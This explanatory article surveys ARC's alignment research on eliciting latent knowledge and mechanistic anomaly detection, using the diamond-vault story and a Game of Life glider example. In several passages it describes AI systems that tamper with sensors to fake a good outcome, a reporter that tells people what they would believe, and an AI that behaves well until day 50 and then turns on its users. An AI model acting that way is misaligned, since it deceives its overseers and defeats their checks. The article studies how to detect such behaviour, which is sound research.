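# Finding gliders in the Game of Life: the Alignment Research Center's use of a toy world in alignment theory

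## The problem ARC wanted to make concrete, and why it chose a simple world

The glider example is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems behave as their builders and users intend. In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, Paul Christiano (2022) used a very simple artificial world to show how somebody might pick out one kind of event inside a computer model that predicts sensor readings. Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical research. The example continues work that ARC had begun a year earlier with a story about a diamond.

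### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates the vault because the controls are too complicated for a person. The system's core component is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage that model rates highly.

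Very different events can produce the same footage. The camera could show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is still there, or because a thief took it and rigged the camera. A search that scores only footage does not favor the first outcome over the second. Yet the predictor's calculation has to distinguish them somewhere, because it could hardly predict the footage correctly after elaborate tampering without keeping track of the tampering. The model has latent knowledge of what happened, in the sense that the information is in its computation but not in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report this knowledge of the world rather than what the sensors will show.

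Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras and other independent sensors is a good idea, but they don't want to depend on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any given set of sensors, and people who must keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system are in an unstable position.

Another obvious idea is to train the model to answer questions. One could add a component, the "reporter", that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's internal picture into human terms, and ARC calls it the direct translator. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. As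 long as the human labellers are right, the two give identical answers, and so training has no grounds for choosing between them. They come apart only when the footage fools people, which is exactly when an honest answer matters. (If the labellers make mistakes, training actually favours the simulator, since it copies the mistakes.)

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later formalised this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the agent, its surroundings and its training reward in a causal diagram, and prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a strategy could still work nearly every time, but the theorem suggests that a guarantee would have to rest on something other than behaviour. ARC proposed looking at how the model arrives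 at its prediction.

### Asking whether the usual reason still holds

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with training cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault, always because it really does stay. In the model's predictions for these cases, millions of pixels form a very specific pattern, a diamond that looks consistent from several camera angles and hardly changes over time. The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its inputs must somehow produce this pattern, and ARC wants to explain how. When the model again predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, ARC asks whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction or whether it came about some other way.

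Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails to cover this case because it relied on the atoms staying in place. The idea is appealing because it needs only a clean set of examples and a good explanation of why they look as they do, without a definition of theft or a list of ways to fool a camera.

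ARC calls the general task mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging outputs that arise through a different mechanism from the one that explains the training data. In symbols, let f be a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as a model combined with a yes-or-no check on its prediction. Let D be the training set, E[f] the average of f over D, and x\* a new input. The question is how much of the deviation

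f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain why f varies on D, and how much from new ones. Say f is 1 when the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 when it doesn't, and say the average on the training set is 0.8. A new case with f = 1 then deviates by 0.2, whether the diamond is safe or a robber has swapped it. The size of the deviation settles nothing, and what matters is where it came from.

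This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which ARC's Mark Xu, in an interview with Daniel Filan, compared to a factory that measures its widgets and throws out any that fall too far from the average. ARC wants to apply the test to the model's reasoning instead. Filan raised the hard case of an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks on day 50. If training stops at day 40, the AI never misbehaves in training. Xu answered that any explanation of the good behaviour has to include the step "the check always finds that it is before day 50". That step is false on day 50, so an alarm can go off before anybody knows what the AI is about to do. Xu granted that harmless changes after training, such as a new calendar year, could also set off the alarm.

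All of this depends on what "explanation" means. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition, but it did have a candidate. (*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes anomaly detection as now "mostly on the back burner".)

### Explanations weaker than proofs

The candidate is the heuristic argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) bases it on a rule of thumb that mathematicians already use, which is to treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. For averages, this means guessing that E[XY] equals E[X] times E[Y].

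Some primes come in pairs that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one x in a hundred would start such a pair, so we should expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, the first being 10,007 and 10,009, though luck accounts for some of the gap. The estimate can be revised if someone points out, for example, that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, which makes x + 2 more likely to be prime. With all the corrections mathematicians know of, the estimate for large numbers is about 30% higher than the first one.

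Sometimes a revision completely overturns the estimate. The same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

The rule also works on computations, which is what ARC needs it for. Christiano and colleagues take a tiny logic circuit with three random input bits and estimate, gate by gate, how often each gate outputs 1. Two gates near the end each output 1 with probability 3/8, and the final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of those two does. Treating the two as independent gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 2/8, or 25%, because the two gates share an input and so give the same output much more often than independent gates would. Accounting for this correlation can correct the estimate. A neural network is a far larger computation, but one can try to estimate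 its behavior in the same way, adding the correlations that turn out to matter.

ARC settles for this instead of a proof mainly because it doesn't expect the proofs to exist. A proof has to rule out every hidden correlation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of balls bouncing around a frictionless table. It is easy to estimate how the balls will spread out, but the same kind of estimate would be badly wrong for a physical system that gave rise to complex life, so a proof would have to show that the balls won't produce anything similar. ARC likewise doesn't expect anyone to prove, for a predictor that contains a detailed simulation of physics, that diamonds tend to stay where they are.

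If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is excellent evidence that it nearly always does, and better evidence than a heuristic argument would be. But unlike a proof, sampling doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way, so it gives us no explanation to check a new case against. On this view, a proof is useful because it shows the structure that produces the result, not because it is certain, and a heuristic argument might show that structure with less work.

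It was uncertain whether heuristic arguments would work, because the theory was unfinished. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good procedure for weighing these arguments should have, but they knew of none with all six. They also show that a valid argument can push an estimate further from the truth, and that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

### Working on paper

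Building on a concept in this condition fits how ARC works. On its home page, ARC says it is dissatisfied with any algorithm if its researchers can see a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down, which lets them rule out most algorithms without implementing them. ARC says this method lets researchers get through many ideas quickly, but may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

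Christiano's essay *My research methodology* gives an example of this. One proposal was to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined that the best predictor might instead simulate the world atom by atom, with nothing to connect the atoms to anything people care about. That story turned out to be inconsistent, since a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that same computer. That removed the objection, but only until Christiano considered a cruder model that was still alien to human thinking, which raised the same problem.

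Readers have objected that real networks don't learn anything so tidy. Christiano replies that messy cognition will probably contain pieces that resemble the tidy kind, and that a method which fails on simple models is unlikely to work on complex ones. This seems right as a defence of counterexamples, because one simple failure is enough to refute a method that is supposed to work whatever the model turns out to be like. A simple success is much weaker evidence, and Christiano accepts that a scheme could work for simple cognition and fail for complex cognition. That caveat applies to the glider example, which is mostly there to show an idea working.

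*Understanding (With) Toy Models*, a philosophy of science paper by Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), distinguishes toy models embedded in a well-confirmed theory from autonomous ones, which are not. A Newtonian model of a sun with a single planet is embedded, and we know fairly well how the simplification relates to real orbits. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households with only a mild preference for similar neighbours end up living apart, is autonomous. The paper argues that embedded models can, under certain conditions, help us understand how something actually happens, while important autonomous ones are sometimes best read as showing how it could happen. *Talk about toy models* goes further and argues that a toy model can serve an important purpose without representing anything.

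We have no well-confirmed theory of what large neural networks compute internally, so ARC's toy world can probably offer only "how possibly" understanding, an account of how something could work rather than how it does. That is still worth having when the proposal is as vague as "check whether it happened for the normal reason".

### Conway's Game of Life

The toy world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It has no players and takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, all the cells update at once according to the states of their eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and any other dead cell stays dead.

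A glider is a pattern of five live cells. It can start as three in a horizontal row, a fourth directly above the right-hand end, and a fifth one row higher, above the middle. At the next step, the top cell and the left-hand end of the row die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells, one just above the left-hand end and one just below the middle, come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. That leaves five live cells in a new shape. Four steps from the start, the original shape returns, one cell further right and one further down. In empty space, this repeats forever.

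Christiano chose Life over real physics because it is much simpler, and he argued that the same ideas should carry over to messier AI systems. Heuristic reasoning about Life wasn't new. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites 2019 work by Cornu and Hilhorst, who used it to estimate how often certain patterns occur. The Alignment Research Center had already put a Life grid on a short list of toy versions of ELK, though it expected all of them to be relatively easy. In such small worlds there is little reason for training to favour a human simulator, so training a classifier to tell the cases apart should work, but the exercise is to tell them apart using explanations.

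Life suits this purpose because its rules refer only to cells and their neighbours, not to gliders. A program can therefore simulate the grid perfectly without any part of it being labelled "glider", much as a simulation of atoms could contain a diamond without any variable for diamonds. Someone has to find the glider in the simulation, and Christiano gives that task to scientists who don't know the rules and can watch only two cells.

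## The worked example: explaining why two sensors fire in sequence

Christiano calls the two cells sensor A and sensor B. They lie on a diagonal, 25 cells apart, and at every timestep each sensor reports whether its cell is alive or dead. The sensors read the cells without disturbing them. A sensor built from live cells inside the grid would be more realistic, but Christiano thinks it would add a lot of complexity without changing the analysis.

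At four steps per cell, a glider takes 100 steps to get from A to B. The scientists don't know this and have only statistics on when the sensors fire. Suppose each sensor fires (finds its cell alive) on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists see this sequence, which they call an A-B pattern, on 0.01% of timesteps. When A fires, B therefore fires 100 steps later one time in ten, rather than the one in a thousand expected by chance. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they don't know what it looks like.

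Christiano made these figures up for illustration, and the post reports no simulation.

The scientists collect many sensor recordings and train a generative model on them. The model is a program that turns a string of random bits into a plausible pair of recordings. It reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns, so something inside it presumably corresponds to gliders. Christiano makes the very convenient assumption that the model uses the random bits to fill a large grid in which 10% of the cells are alive, runs the rules of Life for 1,000 steps, and outputs the 1,000 bits that each sensor would show. The output is tiny compared with the computation behind it. Influence in Life can spread by one cell per step, so by the end about four million starting cells (a square 2,001 cells on a side) can affect what a single sensor shows.

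### Treating every cell as independent

The scientists now want a heuristic argument for why A-B patterns are so common in the model's output. Christiano starts with the crudest one, applying the presumption of independence to every cell at every step and estimating only how likely a cell is to be alive.

Let p be that probability at some step. Each cell has eight neighbours, and the chance that exactly three of them are alive is

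q = C(8,3) p³(1 − p)⁵,

where C(8,3) = 56 is the number of ways to choose three cells out of eight. A cell with three live neighbours will be alive at the next step whatever its state now. Otherwise it has to be alive already and have exactly two live neighbours. The density at the next step is therefore

q + p · C(8,2) p²(1 − p)⁶,

with C(8,2) = 28. At p = 10%, the two terms are 3.3% and 1.5%, which makes 4.8% (Christiano rounds it to 5%). Putting 4.8% back into the formula gives 0.7%, and the steps after that give 0.003% and then about two in a trillion.

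*On patterns and dynamics of Rule 22 cellular automaton* (2020) writes the same formula as 84p³(1 − p)⁶ + 56p⁴(1 − p)⁵, which makes the collapse easier to see. When p is small, only 84p³ matters. There are 84 ways to place three live cells in a 3×3 block, and all of them leave the centre cell alive at the next step. Cubing a small number makes it far smaller, so on this estimate the board is almost empty after four steps.

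The estimate is exact for the first step, because the starting cells are independent. It goes wrong after that because whether a cell lives depends on the 3×3 block around it, and the blocks around two side-by-side cells share six of their nine cells. If each cell starts alive with probability 10%, a hand calculation shows that the cell to the right of a live cell has a 36% chance of being alive after one step, where independence would give 4.8%. Live cells need others close by to survive, and the naive estimate spreads them too thinly. It also leaves out debris, which players of Life call "ash". For example, a 2×2 block of live cells in empty space never changes, because each of the four has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside them has more than two.

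Physicists call this kind of estimate a mean-field approximation, which replaces a cell's actual neighbours with the average cell. *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse* (Reia and Kinouchi, 2014) calculates that, under this approximation, a board that starts 30% alive should settle at 37%, and a board that starts below about 19% should die out. Real boards do neither. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) reports 30 runs on boards of 201 by 201 cells, using Christiano's starting density of 10%. After 5,000 steps, between 2.4% and 3.5% of the cells were alive, with a median of 2.8%. *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life* (Cornu and Hilhorst, 2018) starts from 30% and puts the long-run density of a very large board at 2.872%.

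Reia and Kinouchi also simulated Life with one change, drawing each cell's eight neighbours at random from the whole board at every step. The mean-field prediction was then correct. So the formula summarises the rules correctly, and the error comes from ignoring which cells are next to which. Hill, Stepney and Wan, in *Penrose Life*, attribute the error to "clumpiness".

Christiano says that a more sophisticated argument could take these correlations into account, but this may be hard. The lecture notes *Cellular Automata* report that the simplest approximations don't give even a rough value for the final density, and suggest following the probabilities of whole clusters of cells. Schmickl tried to predict the density from the rules about neighbours and failed. He suspects that nobody can do it without running the simulation, though a few failed models are weak evidence for that. Reia and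 Kinouchi mention an older model, by Bagnoli and colleagues, that predicts the density well. It treats the board as a scattering of small objects that disappear when they collide, rather than following single cells.

For the scientists, though, the wrong density is a side issue. If all cells are independent, then so are A and B, and the predicted rate of A-B patterns is the product of the two firing rates. Correcting the firing rates wouldn't remove the surplus of A-B patterns.

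### Adding the glider

Christiano improves the argument by describing a series of events that ends in an A-B pattern. Five live cells in the starting grid happen to form a glider somewhere on the diagonal that leads through A and B. The cells in its path are all empty. The glider then moves according to the rules of Life, crossing A and, 100 steps later, B.

Christiano puts the chance that a glider appears at about 0.004% per cell. The post doesn't show where this comes from, but it equals 4 × 0.1⁵. A glider goes through four shapes as it moves, any of which can be the start, and each needs five particular cells to be alive. The chance of a clear path is "fairly high" if one trusts the naive estimate, under which the board is almost empty by the third step. The last part of the explanation is certain, since anyone can check it by running the rules. Christiano concludes that A-B patterns should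 occur on about 0.004% of timesteps, which is forty times the rate that independence predicts and two-fifths of the rate the scientists see.

Christiano calls this estimate "still not very good" and names two errors. It leaves out gliders that form later in the run, which lowers the estimate, and it underestimates the ash in the way, which raises it. The post stops there, so the arithmetic that follows is not Christiano's, but it uses the same assumptions.

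Each of the four glider shapes fits in a 3×3 box, and the other four cells of the box must be dead. That multiplies the chance by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, lowering it to 0.0026%. A glider also won't last long with other live cells nearby. If the sixteen cells around the box must be dead too, the chance falls to about 0.0005%.

Counting per timestep, by contrast, raises the estimate. The 0.004% is the chance of a glider at one starting position, but the scientists measure how often A-B patterns occur per timestep, and Christiano goes from one to the other without comment. At any given timestep, a glider can cover sensor A in twenty ways, because each of its four shapes has five live cells and any of them could be the one on the sensor. Each way traces back to a single starting position and has a chance of 0.1⁵, so together they give 0.02%, five times Christiano's figure. Following a single glider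 gives the same factor of five. It makes A fire on five timesteps as it passes, and B fire exactly 100 steps after each of them, so it produces five A-B patterns.

| Cells that must be dead at the start | Chance of a glider per starting position | A-B patterns per timestep, if the path is clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| The other four cells of the 3×3 box | 0.0026% | 0.013% |
| Those four and the sixteen around the box | 0.0005% | 0.0024% |

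The path is a bigger problem. Between A and B, the glider's cells sweep over four diagonals of 25 cells each. If each of these 100 cells were alive with a probability of 2.9%, independently of the others, they would all be empty only about 5% of the time, which is far from "fairly high". This estimate is rough at best, because ash comes in clumps, which leaves larger gaps, but a glider also needs some room on either side.

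A realistic density also raises the firing rates. If about 3% of the cells are alive, a sensor fires on about 3% of timesteps, not 0.1%. Two unrelated sensors would then produce A-B patterns by coincidence on about 0.08% of timesteps, twenty times Christiano's estimate for gliders. In an actual run of this model, most of the A-B patterns might well have nothing to do with gliders.

The closeness of 0.004% to 0.01% isn't meaningful, because one number is invented and the other could easily be off by a factor of ten. But the improved argument does give a reason for A and B to fire together, by pointing to particular events in the model's computation. The scientists can look for those events in a new case, whatever the exact rates are.

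### Was that a glider?

Suppose the model produces a new A-B pattern, and the scientists want to know whether a glider caused it. Their explanation of the training data relies on two events, which Christiano labels X (a glider forms) and Y (its path stays clear). The detector checks whether X and Y happened in the run that produced the new pattern. If both did, the explanation applies to the new pattern, and the scientists attribute the pattern to a glider. If not, they attribute it to coincidence or some other mechanism.

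Say A fires at step 60 and B at step 160. A glider that reaches A at step 60 has moved 15 cells, so it would have been 15 cells back up the diagonal in the starting grid. If there is a glider there, the explanation also requires the cells in front of it to stay empty all the way to B. If there is no glider there, the explanation doesn't cover this pattern, even though the sensors may fire exactly as they would for a glider.

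The check uses the grid inside the model, not the world outside, so if the model is wrong about the world, the detector will be wrong too. That is acceptable for ELK, which aims to elicit what the model knows.

Christiano acknowledges that the scientists could skip all this, because the explanation is simple enough for them to read it, see that a glider is a certain pattern of five cells, and look for that pattern from then on. But he says that "a lot of work is being done by that slippery word 'understand'". Nobody can count on reading an explanation of a model with trillions of parameters in the same way, so ARC wants a precise and fully automatic check.

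In the glider example, an automatic check is easy because the explanation consists of two events that either happen or don't. A heuristic argument about a large network might not divide so neatly, and checking it would then require a way to measure how much of a single case it captures. Christiano didn't know whether this was possible in general. He was "tentatively optimistic", and more confident about one particular scheme, cumulant propagation, but he warned that such a measure might turn out to be a major extra requirement for any theory of heuristic arguments.

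### What the scientists have to know

In a comment under the post, Ramana Kumar pointed out that the naive estimate, in which 10% falls to 5%, requires knowing the rules of Life, which the scientists don't know. He asked whether they ever need to learn the rules, or whether the heuristic arguments can stay opaque to them.

Christiano replied that the scientists don't start out knowing how Life works, "but they do know how their model works." They have the program and can trace every step of its computation. They could follow the heuristic argument themselves, but they don't need to. Christiano cares that the method uses the model's internal workings, even if the scientists never examine them.

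The post says the scientists may have noticed more A-B patterns when there are fewer live cells around A and B. Kumar also asked how they could notice this when they can't see the cells. Christiano admitted that the remark was "confusing shorthand". The scientists would notice that the link between A and B is stronger when both sensors are fairly quiet. With more sensors, they would probably get some idea of which ones are near each other and how active a region is, but they couldn't connect this to live cells until they had explained it inside the model.

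The reply to Kumar's first question clears up the logic, but it also shows how much the example gives the scientists from the start. Their model runs the rules of Life, so anyone who reads its code has read the rules, whether or not they realise that these are the rules of their world. Christiano compares the scientists to people who weigh heuristic arguments about the activations in a neural network (the numbers it computes along the way) without necessarily knowing what those numbers correspond to in the world. Such people would find it much harder to get from "this is how the model works" to "this is a glider".

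## Where the detector struggles: coincidences, glider guns and convincing fakes

So far the explanation has included only one cause, a glider that forms and travels without hitting anything. A fuller explanation that listed every way an A-B pattern can arise would cover every new case, so the detector would never flag anything.

Christiano imagines an explanation with three causes. A glider travels from A to B on 0.004% of timesteps. The two sensors fire 100 steps apart by coincidence on 0.0001%. On 0.000001%, an "acorn", a seven-cell pattern that sprawls outward for thousands of steps, appears between the sensors and sets off both at the right times. (Christiano isn't sure that an acorn can really do this, and uses it to stand for rare mechanisms in general.)

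### Setting a threshold

The explanation is a long series of deductions about the model, so the causes aren't labelled "glider" or "acorn". But the scientists believe that gliders, whatever they are, account for nearly all of the effect in the training data, so Christiano has them set a threshold, say 99.9%, and require that gliders explain at least that much.

It matters which effect they measure.

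| Cause | Rate per timestep | Share of A-B patterns | Share of the A-B correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 0.004% | 97.5% | 99.975% |
| Coincidence | 0.0001% | 2.4% | none |
| Acorn | 0.000001% | 0.02% | 0.025% |

Gliders make up only 97.5% of the A-B patterns. An explanation that covers 99.9% of the patterns has to include coincidences too, and the detector would then accept coincidences as normal. The correlation between the sensors is a better target. It is the excess of A-B patterns over what the separate firing rates predict,

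P(A-B pattern) − P(A) × P(B).

Coincidences occur at exactly the rate that the second term subtracts, so they add nothing to the excess. Gliders alone now account for 99.975% of the effect, which leaves enough margin to drop the acorns. Subtracting coincidences would help even more on a realistic board, where they might far outnumber gliders.

ARC originally hoped to look for the simplest explanation that reaches the threshold, and expected that explanation to leave out the acorns. Christiano thinks this often works, but not always. The newer rule flags a case if any explanation that covers enough of the training effect fails to capture it. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing which part of the explanation is about gliders. If an acorn produced an A-B pattern, the full explanation captures it, but the explanation without acorns doesn't. Because that explanation still covers 99.975% of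 the correlation, the rule flags the pattern.

The Alignment Research Center states the rule more formally for the diamond in the vault. Say the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which occur with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and bad reasons such as tampering make up at most a fraction ε of the total in training. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if its probabilities add up to at least

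(1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The rule for a new case is to find the plausibly good set that explains the least of it, and to assume that something abnormal is going on if that set doesn't explain why the diamond appears safe.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, so it will sometimes flag harmless cases. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion, and there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, any of which can keep a diamond in place. The rule can drop any one kind, so a diamond that stays put because of that kind looks just as suspicious as tampering. ARC considers such failures mild and suggests making ε smaller, or having the AI choose plans that rely on each reason about as often as it normally occurs.

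### Glider guns and clever defences

A glider gun is a pattern that sends out one glider after another. If a gun happens to form and its gliders cross A and then B, anyone who knows Life would say that gliders caused the A-B patterns. The rule would probably still flag them, because the explanation covers a glider that forms at random in the starting grid and then travels from A to B, whereas these gliders came from a gun. Christiano calls this verdict appropriate for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted to detect gliders.

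They could fix this by adding trustworthy examples of glider guns to the training data, but they may not have any. Perhaps guns appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people who label the examples.

The same thing happens in the vault. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, and the AI now stops a robber with a clever defence. The rule can distinguish tampering from an ordinary quiet day, but it can probably distinguish the defence from a quiet day too, so it would flag both as suspicious.

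How much this matters depends on what the detector is used for. In the interview with Filan (2023), Xu describes keeping a list of every mechanism seen in training and flagging everything else. If there are a million training cases and new cases come from the same distribution, false alarms should occur roughly once in a million cases. People could inspect each one and add the harmless mechanisms to the list. That might be enough to catch an AI that behaves well for a long time and then turns on its users. ELK is more demanding, because it needs correct answers in situations unlike the training data. Filan's example of such a situation is a devil who appears and says the AI can keep the diamond only by winning a game of chess.

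Xu answers that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but may be in the vault for any reason. A game of chess is fine as long as the camera then shows a diamond because there is one in the vault.

### The latest common cause

The detector therefore has to check how the glider set off the sensors while ignoring how the glider came about. One sensor isn't enough, because a single chain of causes leads up to its firing and nothing marks where the glider comes in. With two sensors there are two chains, which meet at the glider if we follow them backwards. Christiano proposes to define a glider as the latest common cause of sensors A and B firing.

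To pick it out, the rule considers only explanations that capture all three of these:

1. the A-B correlation in the training data,
2. the fact that A fires in the new case,
3. the fact that B fires in the new case.

It flags the new case if any such explanation fails to capture the A-B correlation there.

In the glider gun case, to explain why B fires, an explanation has to include the fact that a glider passed through A and met no debris afterwards. To explain the training data, it also has to include the general step that such a glider produces an A-B pattern. Together these imply the A-B pattern, so no explanation can leave it out, and the rule accepts the case. But if one glider hits A and a different one hits B, an explanation can deal with each sensor separately without connecting them, so the rule correctly flags the case.

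Xu gives a version with five levers. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. Pulling the first three levers builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth lever switches on one diamond sensor, and the fifth switches on the other. Each lever costs a dollar, so a search for the cheapest way to turn both sensors on will return the two tampering levers for $2 rather than the wall for $3.

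In training, the two sensors almost never gave false readings at the same time. An explanation that leaves out this possibility loses perhaps a thousandth of the training effect, but it explains none of what happens in this case, so the tampering can be detected. With the wall, each sensor is on because the diamond is there, and the explanation of the training data already has to include how a diamond turns on both sensors.

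There is something odd about this. The explanation that exposes the tampering accepts that each sensor is on, but doesn't conclude that both are on. Xu grants that this sounds absurd. It can work only if heuristic arguments, unlike ordinary logic, let us leave obvious conclusions out. ARC's version for the vault, with a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, makes this a little less strange. The explanation keeps the links from "robber tampers" to each sensor and drops only this one:

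Var(robber tampers) → Cov(camera looks good, plate looks good).

The dropped link is the claim that the two sensors tend to agree because robbers tamper in some cases and not in others. Cumulant propagation tracks covariances as separate quantities, so leaving one out is at least imaginable.

Filan raised a related objection, that an AI that wants both sensors to show a diamond is itself a common cause of both readings. Xu replied that the AI's wanting a result isn't enough to explain it, and that an explanation must include the particular thing the AI did to each sensor, but admitted to finding this area confusing.

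Christiano's more basic doubt is about what it means to explain a correlation in one case, since a correlation is a property of many cases. Here too he trusts cumulant propagation more than heuristic arguments in general, and he is "just not sure" that the proposal will work.

He still thinks that a glider probably doesn't count as one if it hits debris on its way to B, starts to fall apart, and then hits a second piece that happens to restore it, unless such repairs were so common in training that the scientists can't exclude them and stay above the threshold. The same event could therefore count as a glider on a cluttered board but not on a tidy one. A glider that gets through only because some machinery clears the debris ahead of it "hopefully" counts. It is more likely to count if the scientists specify gliders as the cause of the exact 100-step delay, since the glider's own motion produces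 that delay with or without the machinery.

### Splitting an explanation on an irrelevant fact

A rule that searches over all explanations is easy to abuse. Suppose X is an event unrelated to gliders, such as four particular cells far from both sensors starting out alive. We can split the argument "sometimes a glider travels from A to B" into two, one for runs where X happens and one for runs where it doesn't. With 10% of cells alive at the start, X happens in 0.1⁴ = 0.01% of runs. If we drop the part for those runs, the argument still covers 99.99% of what it covered before, but it no longer covers any run where X happens.

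The rule would flag every run, because every run has an X like this. About 400,000 of the four million cells that can affect a sensor start out alive, and any four of them qualify.

The trick is logically valid, because I can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the proof that X implies Y never uses X. Requiring the simplest argument might rule it out, but ARC was looking for a fix in the structure of the arguments, and Christiano describes two such fixes.

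One option is to change what it means to capture a case. If the argument from X to Y never uses X, we can make the same argument when X is false, so perhaps it should count as capturing those cases too. The other option is to find a single explanation of the training data first and then consider only parts of it. If the four cells don't appear in that explanation, they won't appear in any of its parts. ARC's rule for the vault works this way, but ARC warns that choosing parts must be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can cherry-pick cases.

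Simple arithmetic, which is not in Christiano's post, suggests that these fixes may not be enough. In a run of 1,000 steps, about 3,600 starting gliders could produce an A-B pattern: four shapes, four ways of lining up with the sensors, and roughly 225 places along the diagonal. If the explanation lists them one by one, each accounts for 0.028% of the correlation. The rule can drop any one of them, so it flags every glider. A stricter threshold doesn't help much, because acorns account for 0.025%. To drop the acorns and keep every glider, the scientists would have to set the threshold between 99.972% and 99.975%. They could hardly find that range without already knowing which patterns were gliders and which were acorns.

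Unlike the four distant cells, a glider's starting position is relevant to the argument. So ARC would also need a reason to count 3,600 copies of the same argument, each shifted by a few cells, as one mechanism. People do this without thinking, but a fully automatic method would need a rule for it.

### Is a perfect copy a strawberry?

Christiano also applies the approach to a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: getting a very smart AI to put a strawberry on a plate. The strawberry's shape, red colour, seeds, flavour and other features, which normally occur together, take the place of the two sensors. Something is a strawberry if it produces all these observations and every explanation that covers 99.9999% of their correlation in training also covers this case. Ideally this would work even if the AI had to fight a military campaign to deliver the last strawberry on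 Earth, and could have delivered a convincing fake instead.

If the latest-common-cause idea works, a strawberry that a robot picks from a field counts as a strawberry, but a laboratory imitation doesn't. More surprisingly, neither does an atom-for-atom copy of a real strawberry, or a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome.

A glider from a gun would count because the same five cells set off both A and B, wherever they came from. A strawberry from a copying machine would not count. A strawberry's colour and flavour come from different molecules, which normally occur together because the same kind of plant makes both. The machine could have copied the red pigment and left out the sugar. If it copied both, that is because of how somebody built it, and we can explain nearly all the strawberries in training without mentioning such machines.

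Christiano at first thought this verdict was a bug, but now thinks it is "exactly the right behavior". He compares it to asking an AI to move him from one place to another. He wouldn't want the AI to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination.

That is a good argument about people and anything else we value as a particular individual, but it is much weaker for strawberries. Someone who wants to eat a strawberry has no reason to refuse a perfect copy, just as a diabetic has no reason to refuse human insulin because bacteria made it. The verdict is acceptable as a precaution, since wrongly rejecting a strawberry does little harm and the same strictness might protect people from replacement. But it seems wrong as an account of what "strawberry" means, and an AI that followed it everywhere would turn down many useful things just because somebody had made them in a new way.

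### Fakes that no test can detect

These verdicts also assume that an efficient method can tell the real thing from the fake by looking at the model's computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether this is always possible, and takes its hardest example from prime numbers.

The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether n divides aⁿ − a. A prime n always passes. But a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, and it passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all happen to divide 560. Suppose we had only this test and asked an AI for a prime with some unusual property. If the property was rare among primes and common among other numbers, we might well get a Carmichael number. An AI's model of the world could likewise predict smiling faces on camera both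 when people are happy and when somebody has tampered with the camera, and we might have no practical way to tell the two cases apart.

Mathematicians did find better tests for primes, but long after they had the Fermat test. ARC knows of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. But the post gives a chance of only about 20% that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. That guess is notably low for what ARC was then calling its plan A.

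### Nanobots and half-finished tampering

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the plan would work even for fakes that can be detected. He set out his objections that year in a series of posts, which ARC recommends to its readers.

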